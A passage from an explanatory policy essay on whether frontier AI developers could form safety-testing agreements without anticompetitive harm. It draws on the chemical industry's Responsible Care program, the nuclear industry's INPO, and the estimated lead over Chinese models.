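An agreement can affect companies that never join it. If banks and government departments buy only models that have passed the members' tests, a small developer has to submit its models to those tests anyway. Singh's ProMarket article on Project Glasswing warns that best practices from such an alliance could become de facto industry standards that keep competitors out. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, describes a broader danger, a "permissioned frontier" where scientists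 can do leading research only if a few people at a few private companies allow it. The cost of computing already does much to limit who can do this research, and an agreement would limit it further if members controlled access to the tests.

Agreements on safety testing could exclude open-weight developers, which publish their models' weights for anyone to download and run. These developers can't withdraw a model once people have copied it, so any danger their testers miss is permanent, which is a strong reason to test such models carefully. But a standard that required safeguards only a closed model can have, such as monitoring every user, would amount to a ban on open weights. According to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026), critics fear that the standards body planned by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic will shut out open-weight developers.

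The companies deny wanting this. Anthropic has stated that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," as Willison reported. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026) reports that in July the biggest AI companies other than Anthropic signed a letter from Nvidia's Jensen Huang supporting open-weight models. But signing a letter commits a company to little. A rule that judges a model by the harm it could do, and lets each developer decide how to reduce that harm, would protect open-weight developers better.

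### Private rules in place of public ones

One of Gomez's two precedents for letting an industry's leaders shape its rules is bond rating. In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission designated three firms whose ratings it would accept, without publishing criteria for how others could qualify. The companies that issued the bonds paid for the ratings. Gomez says that there were still only three firms 25 years later, and that they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities that nearly brought down the world economy.

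His other precedent is a European antitrust exemption from 1985. Carmakers had sought it, arguing that cars were complex and dangerous enough for manufacturers to control who sold and serviced them. The exemption had an end date, but the European Commission renewed it with changes in 1995 and did not open up the trade substantially until 2002.

The rating firms are the closer parallel to AI evaluators, and Karpf has a similar worry about Amodei's plan to put outside evaluators inside each company. He argues that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Without that government backing, he expects the evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company staff they sit beside will eventually apply for jobs at the company. Karpf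 also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

Anthropic can end an auditing arrangement that it made alone, but a contract among several developers could prevent any one of them from dismissing the auditor. Members could also pay into a common fund so that no evaluator relies on the company under review for funding. Even then, the auditor would have far less power than a bank supervisor.

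Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that companies can share safety information without colluding, and that a cartel would weaken the pressure existing liability law puts on them. Lawsuits made cars safer and forced drugmakers to disclose risks, and investors avoid products that could bring ruinous claims. She wants many enforcers, including states and private plaintiffs, so that an industry can't escape the law by capturing one regulator.

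Liability also has limits, because a large enough disaster would exceed what any company could pay, as Askell and her coauthors pointed out. An agreement on testing need not shield developers from claims by injured people, but it could help a defendant indirectly, since a company that followed the industry's standard can cite this as evidence of reasonable care. Courts can reject that argument. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed warnings of a storm and lost their barges. Few tugs carried working radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

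The critics don't agree on an alternative. Karpf and Teachout want public enforcement. Hovenkamp thinks legislation is too political and too slow to keep up, and he prefers a properly run standards organization, with or without government members. Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they still propose a structure for AI safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington." If private talks are only a stopgap, a testing agreement should end when a legal duty to test takes effect, and its members should promise not to cite the agreement as a reason to oppose such a duty.

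### Conditions that would limit abuse

The Mercatus Center comment on competitor collaborations suggests judging them by whether they are likely to restrict output, coordinate prices, exclude rivals or suppress innovation. Six conditions would make each of these outcomes harder to bring about, though none offers complete protection.

| Condition | Abuse it would limit | What it would not prevent |
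|---|---|---|
| Any developer can join on equal terms, with fees based on revenue | Keeping rivals away from tests, warnings or a seal of approval | Small members still need staff to run the tests |
| Every member may test for longer and advertise it | A secret ceiling, like the one in the AdBlue cartel | All members may stop at the minimum |
| Members exchange no prices or product plans | Dividing up customers or timing launches at safety meetings | A warning about a danger can reveal a rival's progress |
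| The terms and their reasons are public | Quiet changes that favor a member | The test questions have to stay secret |
| An outside referee sets the tests and judges breaches | Tests that suit the members' own models | Members may capture whoever appoints the referee |
| The agreement ends on a fixed date | A stopgap that becomes permanent | Members can renew it, as the carmakers' exemption shows |

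The referee is probably the most important of these, because members could misuse any of the other terms if they also interpreted them. Hovenkamp gives the example of *Hydrolevel* (1982), in which competitors submitted false statements that led an engineers' society that writes safety codes to disapprove a rival's valve. The Supreme Court found a basis for antitrust liability. By contrast, in *Eliason*, an appeals court upheld an organization's standards for commercial refrigerators. To win, a manufacturer whose design had failed would have had to show that the organization discriminated against it, or that the organization's conduct as a whole was plainly anticompetitive and unreasonable.

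Singh suggests a further condition for alliances such as Glasswing. A partner with early access to a powerful model should use it only to improve security, not to get a head start with its own products. The same rule could apply to anything a member learns from another member's failed test.

### Would members keep their word?

In a June essay quoted by Willison (2026), Dean Ball, who helped draft the US government's AI Action Plan, wrote that a frontier model earns good margins for only a few months, until competitors catch up, so every week of delay leaves less time to recover its cost. Ball was writing about government limits on releases, but his argument applies to any delay. He later announced that he was joining OpenAI, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

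If a model earns most of its profit in 16 weeks, a developer that waits five weeks while its rivals don't loses nearly a third of that time. If all its rivals wait too, their next models also arrive five weeks later, so the profitable period starts later but isn't much shorter. The developer still has to pay for its data centers in the meantime. But if one strong competitor stays outside the agreement and keeps to its schedule, every member may lose the full five weeks. An outsider therefore makes the agreement more expensive for its members as well as less effective.

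Companies that say they share safety limits have already failed to act together under pressure. In February 2026, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic because it would not lift its limits on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Frontier Voices' *Competition* recounts that Altman wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, then made his own deal with the Pentagon the same week. OpenAI broke no agreement, since it had promised Anthropic nothing, and the Pentagon gave OpenAI terms it had refused Anthropic. But sympathy for Anthropic's position did not stop OpenAI from taking business that Anthropic had lost.

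Developers have a reason to keep their promises if they expect to deal with one another again and can detect cheating. That reason is weaker if they think the next release will decide who wins the race. Two other industries have tried something similar after disasters, with very different results.

### The chemical industry's code

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Within a few years, the main American trade association for chemical makers adopted Responsible Care, a program of safety and environmental codes that every member had to sign. The companies had a shared reputation to protect because the public could hardly tell a careful chemical maker from a careless one. But for its first decade or so, the program had no explicit penalties and didn't require outside inspection.

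King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program reduced pollution. They used the US government's records of toxic releases to follow 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They compared each plant's emissions, weighted by toxicity, with the norm for its size and industry. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some of the results suggest that they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in their industry were also more likely to be members, which suggests that some joined to improve their reputation.

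The study was observational, so members may have differed from other companies in ways the data didn't capture. But the comparison over time makes it hard to argue that the program was reducing its members' pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later found that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants between 1988 and 2001.

In a separate study of 2,963 plants over the same years, the same two researchers estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an accident by about 69%, a much better result than they found for pollution. One possible reason is that an accident damages the company's own plant and injures its workers, while most pollution harms other people. If so, a weak agreement among AI developers might reduce failures that embarrass them in front of customers, such as a chatbot leaking private data. It would do much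 less to reduce dangers to people who never bought the product, because developers' own incentives to prevent those are weakest.

### How nuclear operators inspect one another

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. All of them belong to it. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other operators spends weeks at each plant and rates it. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shows them to the other companies' chief executives, which is uncomfortable for the head of a badly run plant.

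In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO, Joseph Rees explains that peer pressure was sometimes not enough on its own. INPO had criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting enough change. In March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sent the plant's owner a scathing assessment, and the owner's top two executives left the following year.

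Insurers add to the pressure. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership for coverage and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Federal law also makes every operator pay part of the cost of a sufficiently serious accident at any plant, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor. Each operator therefore has a direct financial interest in how carefully the others work.

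In 2010, INPO's president told the commission investigating that year's Gulf of Mexico oil spill that a typical plant had gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none. The improvement is impressive but hard to attribute to INPO. The NRC also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Every operator joined INPO, so unlike in the chemical industry, there are no non-members to compare them with.

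| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Mostly the members themselves | Expert teams with staff from other operators | Outside evaluators at some companies, and auditors that others have agreed to hire |
| Cost of falling short | No explicit penalty | Pressure from other executives, higher premiums, possible shutdown by the NRC | Mainly bad publicity |
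| Who pays for one member's disaster | Mainly that company | All operators share the largest costs | Mainly that company and its victims |
| Competition between members | Strong | Weak, especially in the 1980s | Very strong |

AI companies share a reputation, as companies in both industries do, because a disaster with one company's model would probably bring stricter rules for all of them. They could also adopt regular inspections and ratings that rival executives can see. But they could not use inspectors from competitors, since an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks at Anthropic would learn its trade secrets. Embedded evaluators from an independent group are a reasonable substitute.

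In the 1980s, nuclear operators had little to gain from undercutting one another. Most were regional monopolies whose customers couldn't switch, so a long safety shutdown didn't send an operator's customers to a rival. AI developers would be trying to match INPO's candor in a far more competitive market, without a regulator that can shut them down. A law could create such a regulator and make developers share the cost of a large disaster. Insurers could apply some of the same pressure without a new law. Hovenkamp notes that they often belong to standards organizations and sometimes refuse to cover products that don't meet the standards.

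### Outsiders and the Chinese lead

Critics on the other side think such agreements would restrain American developers too much, and that careless competitors would overtake them. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of about seven months between 2023 and 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. That fits Amodei's September estimate of 6 to 12 months. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so roughly the same gap applies to open-weight models. Epoch's figure is an average over many abilities, though, so a Chinese model can be closer in one area than in another.

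Suppose the members of an agreement are 30 weeks ahead of other developers, and the agreement adds five weeks of testing to each model. If members can develop their next models during the tests, they lose five weeks once and stay 25 weeks ahead. If they can't, they lose five weeks with each generation, and their lead is gone after six, which takes a year if a new generation comes every two months.

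Even this overstates the loss if Chinese developers make some of their progress by copying American models. If half of their progress depends on American releases, each five-week delay shortens the members' lead by two and a half weeks, and the lead lasts 12 generations instead of six. Nobody knows the actual share, and it may fall as Chinese developers do more of their own research.

Supporters of pacing mostly have the smaller sacrifice in mind. Zvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most of the July petition's signatories want AI to advance at least as fast as the opposition's. He quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not fitting a rocket engine to the car. An agreement to spend a few weeks running a list of tests would be pacing in this sense. An agreement that stopped members from training new models for a year could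 lose them the lead, and they would probably abandon it well before then.

Developers outside the agreement that don't test would still release dangerous models. According to Mills, the research group Concordia AI found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety evaluation results with any release between July 2025 and June 2026. The other five may have tested without publishing the results, but a buyer can't rely on that.

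Careful testing by the leading developers is useful even if nobody else does it. If members find that a new model can break into hospital networks, and comparable open-weight models are about seven months away, hospitals have about seven months to repair their systems. A leader that cut its tests short might not learn of the danger until attackers did. This benefit depends on a member being first, and it shrinks as outsiders catch up. An American competitor outside the agreement may be only weeks behind, so it is a more immediate threat than a Chinese one.
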